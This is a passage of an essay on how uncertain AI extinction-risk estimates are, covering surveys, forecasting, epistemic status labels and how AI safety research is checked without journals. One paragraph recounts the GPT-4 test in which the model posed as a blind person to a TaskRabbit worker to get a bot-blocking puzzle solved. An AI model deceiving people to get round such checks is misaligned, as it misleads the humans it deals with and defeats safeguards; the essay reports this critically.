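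The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives a more balanced list, in which some biases raise estimates and others lower them. The most striking evidence is a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the median answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

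This looks like anchoring, the tendency to guess close to a number one has just seen. Neither version of the question is neutral, because the lightning example suggests tiny numbers and asking for a percentage discourages them, since people seldom use percentages below 1% in everyday life. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a huge factor, and there is no way to tell which from the survey.

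Misplaced modesty can also inflate an estimate. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might give the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, thinking that a lower figure would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high. Mistakes can be this large because a small probability has no obvious lower limit above zero. By contrast, someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is larger than a village's and smaller than a few billion.

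More data wouldn't necessarily make such estimates more reliable. Researchers have compiled records of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and found that attacks become rarer in a regular pattern as the number of deaths rises. titotal extends this pattern to an attack that kills everyone and gets a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years, but advises readers not to take the answer very seriously. The death tolls of the worst attacks on record are about seven orders of magnitude short of extinction, and a slight bend in the trend line over that range would make the answer a thousand times smaller.

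Biases can also lower estimates, because people tend to expect the future to resemble the present and to avoid frightening information. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse than to inform. If so, that applies to a reassuring estimate of 0.01% as much as to an alarming one of 10%.

### What numbers add to words

Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of forecasters. Hickman was a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus and had worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, so the reply defends its author's own profession. Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is "negligible". They don't say how large an increase they expect,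 or what counts as negligible.

Vague words have misled governments before. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

People can also hold forecasters to account more easily when forecasts are numerical. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Its users put the chance at 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. Hickman would judge commentators on AI in the same way, and give less weight to anyone who dismisses AI as hype after its progress has repeatedly surprised them.

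In one of Hickman's own examples, a person puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand after such an attack. These estimates contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's original total. Nobody could have caught the contradiction if the person had said "very unlikely" each time.

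Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether precise numbers are also more accurate. They took 888,328 forecasts about world politics, which 1,832 people had made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015, and rounded them to imitate vaguer language. When they kept only two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", the average Brier score got 31% worse. With seven equal categories it got 2% worse for forecasters as a whole and 40% worse for superforecasters, so rounding threw away the most information from the best people. (US intelligence research money paid for the work, and two of its authors, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, had led the project that collected the forecasts.)

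The study has two limits when applied to extinction risk. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results don't cover forecasts many years ahead. And precision helped least reliably at the extremes, where extinction estimates usually lie. When the researchers replaced every forecast between 0% and 14% with about 7%, superforecasters' scores got much worse, but for forecasters as a whole the score on the median question improved slightly. The study doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk decades in advance.

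Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the fear that numbers lend guesses false authority in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received verbal ones, and more willing to gather further information, which is the opposite of what a false sense of rigour should cause. But when the professionals had to make estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor forecasters. The experiments suggest that officials can handle numbers better than Narayanan and Kapoor fear, and that overconfidence among the people producing them may be the bigger problem.

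### Popper's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities in principle. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this view in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, known as critical rationalists, reject such probabilities when the event depends on future discoveries. Popper argued in 1957 that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict that growth scientifically, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

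The physicist David Deutsch, whom Walker interviews in *Against Bayesianism*, illustrates this with energy. A forecaster in 1900 couldn't have included nuclear power, because nobody knew that radioactivity could produce energy. Even a forecaster who somehow knew about nuclear power might have wrongly concluded that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, without foreseeing the environmental movement that opposed it. Walker asked whether estimates like Toby Ord's, a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, should help set priorities. "Basically, absolutely not", Deutsch said, making an exception for cases such as known asteroids, where the probability comes from a good explanation.

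People can judge how likely a discovery is, even though Popper's argument shows that nobody can describe one before making it. A drug company doesn't know which molecule will cure a disease, yet it has to judge its laboratory's chances before paying for the search. Popper himself allowed predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions.

Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that predicting dangerous AI is harder than predicting the climate in 2100, but not a different kind of problem. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Vaden Masrani answers that climate science uses physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasts extend trends, which stop. A child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. This is a good reason to distrust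 a date extrapolated from a rising trend. But no physical law fixes how much carbon people will emit, so climate projections are also conditional on what people do, and AI forecasters can state their conditions in the same way.

The objection would also rule out some of Deutsch's own claims. He told Walker that only the rapid growth of knowledge can rescue a civilisation, which is a claim about what future knowledge will do. The LessWrong page *David Deutsch on how to think about the future* summarises a 2011 talk in which he said that attempts to predict the unknowable will be biased towards bad outcomes. The summary includes the question of how anyone could know the direction of the bias if the outcome is unknowable.

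### Deciding without a number

One commenter on that page argued that a forced bet would reveal the probability anybody assigns to an event. If people must bet but can choose their side, the odds at which they switch sides show how likely they think the event is.

A government faces a choice like this whenever it accepts or rejects a policy. Suppose a one-year pause in AI development would cost $8 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. Suppose also that the government values each of the world's 8 billion lives at $1 million, so that extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. (All these figures are invented.) If the risk is p, the pause is worth its cost when

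0.1 × p × 8,000 > 8, or p > 1%.

A government that weighs costs and benefits this way and rejects the pause is acting as if the risk is below 1%, even if it never publishes a number. Friedman and colleagues make the same point about foreign policy, arguing that nobody can support a costly plan without believing it is likely enough to succeed.

However, the government's choice shows only which side of 1% it has bet on. It doesn't show that officials have an exact figure in mind, let alone that forecasters could supply one. Someone who isn't forced to bet can also reasonably refuse both sides at any odds between, say, 0.1% and 10%.

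### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019 with a large Open Philanthropy grant. Lohn argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. The roll of a six-sided die is random, but if you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, you are also ignorant of what is on the other three.

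Lohn divides a person's view into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the star these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn then defines three measures:

- Belief = C, the strength of the evidence for the event. For the star it is 1/6.
- Plausibility = C + I, whatever the evidence against the event has not ruled out. For the star it is 4/6.
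- Probability = C / (C + N), which ignores the unseen sides. For the star it is 1/3.

Lohn applies this to a Forecasting Research Institute study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25%. The study didn't measure ignorance, so Lohn supplies possible values for it.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of catastrophe (C) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
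| Certain of no catastrophe (N) | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance (I) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| **Belief** | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| **Plausibility** | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| **Probability** | 0.1% | 25% |

With these values, the groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250 even though they agree completely on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is. They disagree about the evidence that things will be fine, so studying whether safeguards work would do more to settle their dispute than collecting more stories of disaster.

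Lohn admits that, judging by the reasons they gave, the real groups probably also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. The example also depends on Lohn's formula for turning the three parts into a probability, which assumes that the unseen sides of the die resemble the seen ones. If the groups instead split their ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, their probabilities would be about 25% and 50%, and most of the gap would disappear.

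Combining experts' views makes things worse. In another of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the rest of each view is ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining them, if the rest is certainty that all will be well. Lohn acknowledges such problems and concedes that people have had less practice at estimating Belief than probability. The most useful part of the proposal, which needs no mathematics, is that officials who ask an expert for a probability should also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

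### Policies that suit a range of risks

A simpler way to admit ignorance is to give a range, such as 0.38% to 3%, the superforecasters' and AI specialists' medians in the 2022 tournament. But a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty often includes the point at which the decision changes. The imaginary pause is justified only if the risk is above 1%, so this range doesn't settle whether to pause.

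Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments look for policies that are compatible with many estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Suppose a rule requiring companies to report AI accidents costs $10 billion, saves $15 billion by preventing ordinary accidents, and removes 1% of the extinction risk. The table gives the net benefit of this rule and of the pause, using the same invented value for human life.

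| Risk of extinction | Reporting rule | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | +$0.005 trillion | −$8 trillion |
| 0.38% | +$0.3 trillion | −$5 trillion |
| 3% | +$2.4 trillion | +$16 trillion |

The reporting rule is worthwhile in every row, so people with very different p(doom)s could all vote for it. But at 3% the pause does far more good than the rule. A reader of the essay raised a similar objection, asking whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A government that considers only policies that are worthwhile at negligible risk assumes that doing too much is a worse mistake than doing too little.

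Some legal scholars favour the opposite assumption. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the maximin strategy of choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. Officials who applied maximin to the range in the table would consider only the 3% row and choose the pause. In effect, the most worried forecaster whom they take seriously would make the decision. They would still need probabilities, because maximin's supporters reserve it for "nontrivial" risks of catastrophe, and somebody has to decide which risks those are.

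### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Expected value is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it is. The Forecasting Research Institute got two very different answers from the public about the chance of extinction, 2% and 1 in 30 million, by wording its question differently. For the 8 billion people now alive, the first means an expected 160 million deaths and the second about 270. The higher estimate would make AI a top priority for any government, while the lower would justify hardly any government action.

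The difference stops mattering if the calculation includes everyone who might ever live. In a title, Masrani mocks a figure of a hundred billion trillion (10²³) future lives. Multiplied by 1 in 30 million, that is still more than 3,000 trillion expected lives, so preventing extinction would outrank every present problem even on the lower answer. If the probability were a billion times smaller, the result would still be millions of lives, so the evidence about AI has almost no influence on the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, and say that it strongly influences the AI safety community.

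Rationalists and effective altruists have worried about the same problem for years. In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined a mugger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. However small the chance that the threat is true, the mugger can name enough victims to outweigh it. Yudkowsky thought paying would be absurd but had no satisfactory rule to explain why.

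Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, argued in 2011 that donors shouldn't take rough estimates of expected value literally. They should combine an estimate with what they already know about how much good such projects usually do. In a simple version, most projects have effects within about 1 unit of zero, following a bell curve. If a new estimate is X, with a typical error of s, the donor should expect an effect of

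X / (1 + s²).

A claim of 10 units with an error of 1 shrinks to 5, while a claim of 1,000 units with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001, so the larger claim ends up with the smaller estimate. Much of this shrinkage comes from using a bell curve, which gives enormous effects almost no probability from the start. Someone who believes a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest would shrink the larger claim less.

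Others in the movement would keep expected value but distrust the numbers people put into it. In the EA Forum debate under *A case against strong longtermism*, one commenter argues that the alternatives to expected value are worse, because they can lead people to avoid useful information, and instead blames the practice of making up subjective probabilities. Another Forum essay, *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset*, points out that humans shouldn't necessarily attach a probability to everything, even if ideally rational beings would.

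Most prominent warnings about AI don't rely on this kind of multiplication, because the probabilities behind them aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% would mean about 30 million expected deaths among people now alive. People don't call fire insurance a Pascal's wager, even though most houses never burn down. Critics who bring up Pascal are answering a different argument, and the relevant objection to these estimates is that they may be wrong.

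### Which uses survive

A p(doom) already includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor used asteroids to illustrate the problem. If everyone is confident that space agencies would deflect a large asteroid, they will put the chance of one wiping out humanity close to zero, but that is no reason to stop preparing to deflect one. The superforecasters' 1% estimate for Carlsmith's scenario likewise assumes that people would probably contain the worst failures, so a minister who cites it as a reason to do nothing makes that assumption less likely to hold.

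A p(doom) on its own is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a policy, even if it is accurate, because officials need to know how much a particular measure would change the risk. As a step towards this, the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* suggests separating the chance of doom if companies build AI with current methods under present conditions from the overall chance of doom. Conditional estimates are still guesses, but comparing them shows how much the forecaster thinks a change of course would reduce the risk.

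Policymakers can't base a safety budget on averages of survey answers, because rewording the question can change the average by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The averages can show that many informed people are worried, though the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement showed this without a number. Extinction estimates remain useful for finding out where two people disagree, as Carlsmith intended, and for checking whether a policy would be worthwhile across the range of risks that informed people consider realistic.

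Forecasts of nearer events can be more useful to policymakers, because forecasters can build up a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, provided the question is about something that matters outside an exam. Hickman thinks the exact spread of p(doom)s matters less to policymakers than identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe. A government could act on both suggestions by asking forecasters how likely an AI-enabled attack on the power grid is within two years, and deciding now what it would require of AI companies if one happened.

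## Epistemic status labels and other ways of stating confidence

An epistemic status label is a note at the top of a text in which the author explains how confident they are and why. Unlike a p(doom), it usually covers a whole essay, and most authors write it in words. One EA Forum writer chose "Pretty confident. But also, enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship", and another "Divine revelation". Such labels are common on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where many claims about AI risk first appear.

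### Where the habit began

The habit seems to have started with the blogger muflax, whose *Epistemic State* (2011) explained why pages on the site carried markers such as "believed". muflax no longer believed some old texts and didn't want to delete them, but feared that readers would take them for current views. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist popular with rationalists, "stole" the idea, as Gwern put it (quoted in Rice), and used a fixed list of probability words borrowed from intelligence analysts. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten made the labels free-form. Appleton's examples include "more crackpottish than usual" and "very speculative and not necessarily endorsed".

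By 2018 some LessWrong users thought joke epistemic status labels had become too common. In a thread called *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, Raemon (2018) proposed a menu of three labels: exploratory, my best guess and authoritative. A user called quanticle supported the menu provided authors couldn't write their own labels instead, because most free-form labels only let them "signal how witty and subversive they are". Fixed labels would let readers compare posts. Another user objected that every option on such a menu tends to be slightly wrong. Raemon admitted not having checked whether the three labels fitted existing posts.

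### What a good label contains

The EA Forum's explainer, *Epistemic status*, recommends that authors disclose possible biases (such as money from an organisation they discuss), their main reasons, their qualifications, the time they spent and the feedback they received. These facts are often more useful than the confidence level, because readers can't tell from a bare "60%" whether the author weighed strong evidence on both sides or hardly looked. In one of the explainer's examples, a writer on information security reports one year in a junior consulting job and experience of five projects, so readers can decide how much weight to give that background.

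A single confidence figure for a long text is also ambiguous. If an essay makes five independent claims and its author is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the author could honestly write either "90%" or "59%" at the top. The explainer therefore suggests separate notes for different sections.

### Reasoning transparency

In December 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published guidance on what its staff call reasoning transparency, which applies the same idea throughout a document. He advises writers to open with a summary linked to the supporting sections, point out which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. The support could be a study they examined carefully, one they skimmed, or a vague impression from talking to experts. One of his model phrases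 is "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which he notes would rarely appear in a scientific paper.

His best examples are claims that others could test. In a report on insomnia, he wrote that he had found nearly all the relevant research reviews, and added in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five that met certain conditions. A reader could check this by searching for more and counting them.

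The examples about AI are harder to test. Open Philanthropy's staff gave "transformative" AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years "with moderate robustness", and at least a 1% chance "with high robustness". These labels mean that new evidence could easily push the estimate below 10% but probably not below 1%. The staff also doubted that anyone could clearly build an advanced AI agent that avoided all the problems they were discussing. They wrote that their reasoning "cannot be easily summarized" and came from reading and many informal conversations. Saying so was honest and lets readers know they are relying on the staff's judgement, but outsiders can't check the conversations.

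### Bets and lists of mistakes

Authors can also back their claims with money. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky could benefit from the bet even if the world ended. But the terms resemble an ordinary loan, since doubling money in 13 years takes a return of only about 5.5% a year. Someone who thought AI was unlikely to end the world might accept them just to get the cash. The bet shows that Yudkowsky was willing to commit publicly to a date, but it is weak evidence of the probability he had in mind.

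GiveWell and 80,000 Hours publish lists of their own mistakes. GiveWell's list includes an episode in 2007 when its founders promoted GiveWell online while concealing who they were. GiveWell deserves some credit for candour in publishing something so embarrassing. But each organisation's staff decide what counts as a mistake, and they don't count the judgements they got right, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the lists.

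### Weak work and false modesty

Few people score the labels. Nobody can mark "very speculative" right or wrong, and readers can score "60%" only if the essay specifies an event and a deadline. Alexander published yearly lists of predictions with percentages and graded them afterwards, but these were separate from the labels on his essays.

Labels can also make it easier to publish weak work. Zuegel (2018), in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, admits to first using them as "a hack in order to publish half-baked ideas". An essay suggesting that totalitarian government might make sense on a very small scale had sat in a folder for years, because Zuegel could argue the opposite just as well. With a label, it seemed fit to share. Zuegel argues that people should be able to explore odd ideas without staking their identity on them. That is reasonable for a blog, but it means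 the essay's publication is no evidence that Zuegel believed it.

The journalist Ezra Klein, a co-founder of Vox who likes many of these writers, raised a different worry on a 2021 podcast from 80,000 Hours. He described seeing "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of "super aggressive argumentation". He suspected that readers might decide that such a self-critical author must be right, rather than become more careful. Some authors write this way for a practical reason. Raemon cites the blogger Sarah Constantin, who explained that she had written a post more confidently than she felt because she found it harder to think while trying to sound modest. A label lets her state her doubts separately, but this works only if readers remember it. The EA Forum's explainer acknowledges that they often don't, especially when the author has some status, and advises authors to repeat serious doubts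 in the body of the text.

Acting decisively on an uncertain belief isn't hypocritical in itself. The staff of 80,000 Hours can reasonably concentrate on AGI without being sure when it will arrive. An author is more likely to be feigning uncertainty about a claim if they can't name any evidence that would change their plans.

### How a survey lost its caveats

A label doesn't help readers who come across the claim elsewhere. A well-documented example began in August 2022 with a survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. AI Impacts warned in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the results were preliminary and had "a higher than usual chance of inaccuracy".

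The next day Grace (2022), who worked on the survey, reported median answers to two questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median chance that AI would cause such an outcome was 5%, but the median chance that it would happen because humans failed to control AI was 10%. Grace called this odd, since the second event is one way for the first to happen, and pointed out that different people had answered the two questions.

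Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in the New York Times in March, whether readers would board an aeroplane if half its engineers saw a 10% chance of a fatal crash. They wrote that half of the more than 700 academics and researchers who answered a survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment "from future AI systems". Stuff (2023), a South African technology magazine, repeated the sentence the following month.

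The essay paired the wording of one question with the result of the other. The 10% median came from the question about losing control, but the essay's wording matches the general question, which had a median of 5%. Fewer than half of those who answered the general question can therefore have said 10% or more. The number of people was also misleading. AI Impacts invited 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses, but according to *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, only 162 people answered the question about control, and 81 of them said 10% or more. Harris went further in a presentation quoted in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go*, attributing the belief to "50 percent of AI researchers".

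The critics exaggerated too. They calculated a response rate of 4% by dividing 162 by 4,271, although many respondents never saw that question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods also argues that too few people dropped out partway to change the medians much. But the 83% who never responded may have been less worried than those who did. When researchers repeated the survey in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Harari and colleagues' "half" was therefore near the top of a realistic range. AI Impacts had published the caveats, but campaigners outside the organisation left them out.

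### Graphs and citations

METR's best-known graph shows the length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors complained that people overstate the precision of such figures. The tasks were mostly software and research. When METR applied the method to tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, the estimates were 40 to 100 times shorter.

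Even so, The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists cite the graph as proof that AGI is close, while some people worried about safety cite it as proof of a coming apocalypse. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus found that none of the social media posts he saw considered whether a result about software might not apply to everything else. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* accepts that METR itself was open about its unrealistic tasks, but argues that it was less open about how small and biased its sample of human workers was.

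The uncertainty grows when forecasters extend the graph. The METR author notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption about how fast the trend will accelerate can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to base that assumption on.

Citations can hide weak evidence as well. In 2023 *Propaganda or Science* examined every source on biological weapons in a policy paper about open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Apart from statements by Anthropic based on unpublished data, the evidence came down to one experiment without a control group, so nobody could tell whether a chatbot had helped people more than a search engine would have. The authors of one uncontrolled study agreed that it didn't show that current open models significantly increase the risk, but stood by their warning about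 future ones. (The critic dropped a caveat too, by describing the policy paper as a call for a ban. It had concluded that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly "at least initially".)

### Official scales

Intelligence agencies have struggled with vague words since at least 1951, when US analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Caplan retells the story on Econlib (2017) and passes on his son's suggestion that every serious book should open with a glossary of its author's probability words.

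The US agencies now have a fixed scale, as does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The last column shows the list that Kesselman drew from US intelligence estimates and that Gwern adapted.

| | IPCC | US intelligence | Kesselman |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 66–100% | 55–80% | 56–70% |
| "Unlikely" | 0–33% | 20–45% | 31–45% |
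| Lowest category above impossible | "exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% | "almost no chance", 1–5% | "remote", 1–15% |

These scales work badly for extinction risks. A US analyst could describe a 5% risk of extinction as "almost no chance", although it would mean 400 million expected deaths. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is below the range the American scale covers.

Official scales have an advantage over a label like "60%" because they separate the likelihood of an event from the strength of the evidence. IPCC authors rate their confidence from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. A 2015 US intelligence directive tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers won't confuse them. Lohn's proposal for p(doom) has the same purpose. IPCC authors also have to agree on the wording and answer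 outside reviewers, while a blogger can choose a label without consulting anyone.

### How readers take stated uncertainty

Readers often misinterpret probability terms even when an official scale defines them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what probabilities sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely", which means at least 90%, to mean about 70%. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the researchers printed the numerical range beside the words, which anyone writing an epistemic status label could also do.

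Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw the statement noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement was in words. Fear of losing readers' trust is therefore a weak reason to leave out a numerical range.

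No published study appears to have tested epistemic status labels. Van der Bles and colleagues studied short factual statements, whereas a label describes an author's confidence in a long argument, so their results don't settle whether Klein is right that labels can make readers too trusting. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving people the same essay on AI risk with and without a label, then asking a week later what they believed and how sure they thought the author had been.

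## How research is checked without journals

Authors use epistemic status labels to tell readers what they think of a claim, but readers also need to know whether anyone else has examined it. In most sciences, journals and conferences send each paper to a few experts, who look for faults before it is published. Much research on AI safety reaches the public without this review.

A finding may start as a post on LessWrong or on the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for specialists that the same team runs. Readers vote on the post and argue in the comments. The authors may also release a preprint, a paper that no journal has reviewed yet. A funder reads it and pays for more work, a journalist reports the result, and eventually someone cites it in a policy paper. Any of these people could check the finding, but each can also assume that somebody before them did.

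A famous story about a deceptive AI also lost context as it was retold. In its 2023 safety report on GPT-4, OpenAI described a test in which the model tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job site, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The model posed as a blind person to explain why it needed help. The New York Times later retold the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that people rarely mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which couldn't do so itself. The prompts and transcripts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the model to lie.

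### Votes and entry on the forums

According to LessWrong's FAQ, an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this". A high score therefore shows that readers found a post worthwhile, but not that they checked it. Votes also carry more weight when they come from users with more karma, which is the total score of a user's posts and comments. If a high-karma user's vote counts five times as much as a newcomer's, four such users can outvote nineteen newcomers.

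The EA Forum has a similar system. *Revisiting the karma system*, an essay posted there, argues that weighted votes increase groupthink, because the people with the most karma tend to be the most committed to the movement. Defenders reply that users with high karma usually have good judgement, and that weighted votes keep moderation manageable. Both forums now let users vote separately on whether they value a comment and whether they agree with it, so a reader can upvote a good objection to their own view even if they disagree with it.

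Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but moderators look at each new user's first contribution and may reject it. They also choose about three posts a week to email to more than 30,000 subscribers. Authors can get rid of critics more easily than they could get rid of a journal's reviewers. With 50 karma they can delete comments on their personal blog posts and ban people from commenting there, and with 2,000 they can do the same on front-page posts. Authors who choose the "Reign of Terror" moderation style warn readers that they will delete anything annoying.

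The Alignment Forum is much harder to enter. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the forum had about 50 to 100 members, who could post without approval and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working on alignment for a living wasn't enough to qualify for membership. Outsiders could submit a post and get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence explaining any rejection. *Welcome & FAQ!* treats readers' ratings as a form of peer review, but unlike a journal's reviewers, members don't have to read any particular post closely.

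The standard for membership is also hard to define. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator says the main test is whether they would reliably promote a person's comments, but admits it is difficult to say what makes a comment helpful. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an academic complains of applying three times and reaching the team only through a personal contact. The academic thought it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum.

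An administrator apologised for the confusion but defended the high bar. Almost all the researchers the team had consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because they expected poor discussion. The administrator added that most academic discussion happens in private, whereas anyone can read the Alignment Forum and comment through LessWrong. The academic replied that anyone can submit a paper to a conference. Both have a point, since the forum is more open to readers than a conference but less open to unknown contributors.

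### An outside study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, where Narayanan and Kapoor also work, examined this culture in a 2024 article for the journal First Monday. They treated AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and described how it works in online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

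Ahmed and colleagues open their article with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads its recommended books and forums, and decides to work on risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety research on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other in this way, and that members then carry the ideas into companies, universities and government.

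Prizes can be a way to check research without journals. In the contest that Bates entered with the 1.6% estimate, the funder invited disagreement but also decided which kinds counted as useful.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the AI safety community and deliberately do not compare it with other research communities, so it is hard to say how unusual it is. Physicists also recruit students, award prizes and judge one another's papers. The study explains how a mistake could spread unchallenged through the AI safety community, but someone would have to examine particular claims to find out whether that has happened.

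### Why researchers stay away from academic venues

*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, criticises how the field publishes. Transformer's primary funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the research that the article criticises. This makes the criticism more credible, since the site had little to gain from it.

The article cites David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

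Researchers who talk only to colleagues will hear only their colleagues' objections. According to *Transformer*, specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, keep reinventing existing methods. In the interview *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, Krueger says that machine learning researchers and people worried about existential safety don't appreciate each other's perspectives.

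In *Publish or perish*, on LessWrong, Krueger (2023) offered the more cynical explanation that researchers who don't publish formally create a "moat" around their work, because anyone who wants to build on it has to talk to them, and stronger competitors stay away. Commenters found this implausible, since forum posts are free to read while many journals charge for access. They thought researchers simply judged that formal papers weren't worth the time.

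One commenter estimated that getting results into a conference would at least halve the other useful work some people did. Another replied that researchers were doing the wrong calculation, because they do the work of publishing while others get most of the benefit. This second commenter, who writes for both forums and journals, also warned that outside reviewers would quickly dismiss some forum work as a repeat of research its authors had never heard of. If that is right, skipping review saves less time than it seems to, because some of that time goes into repeating existing research.

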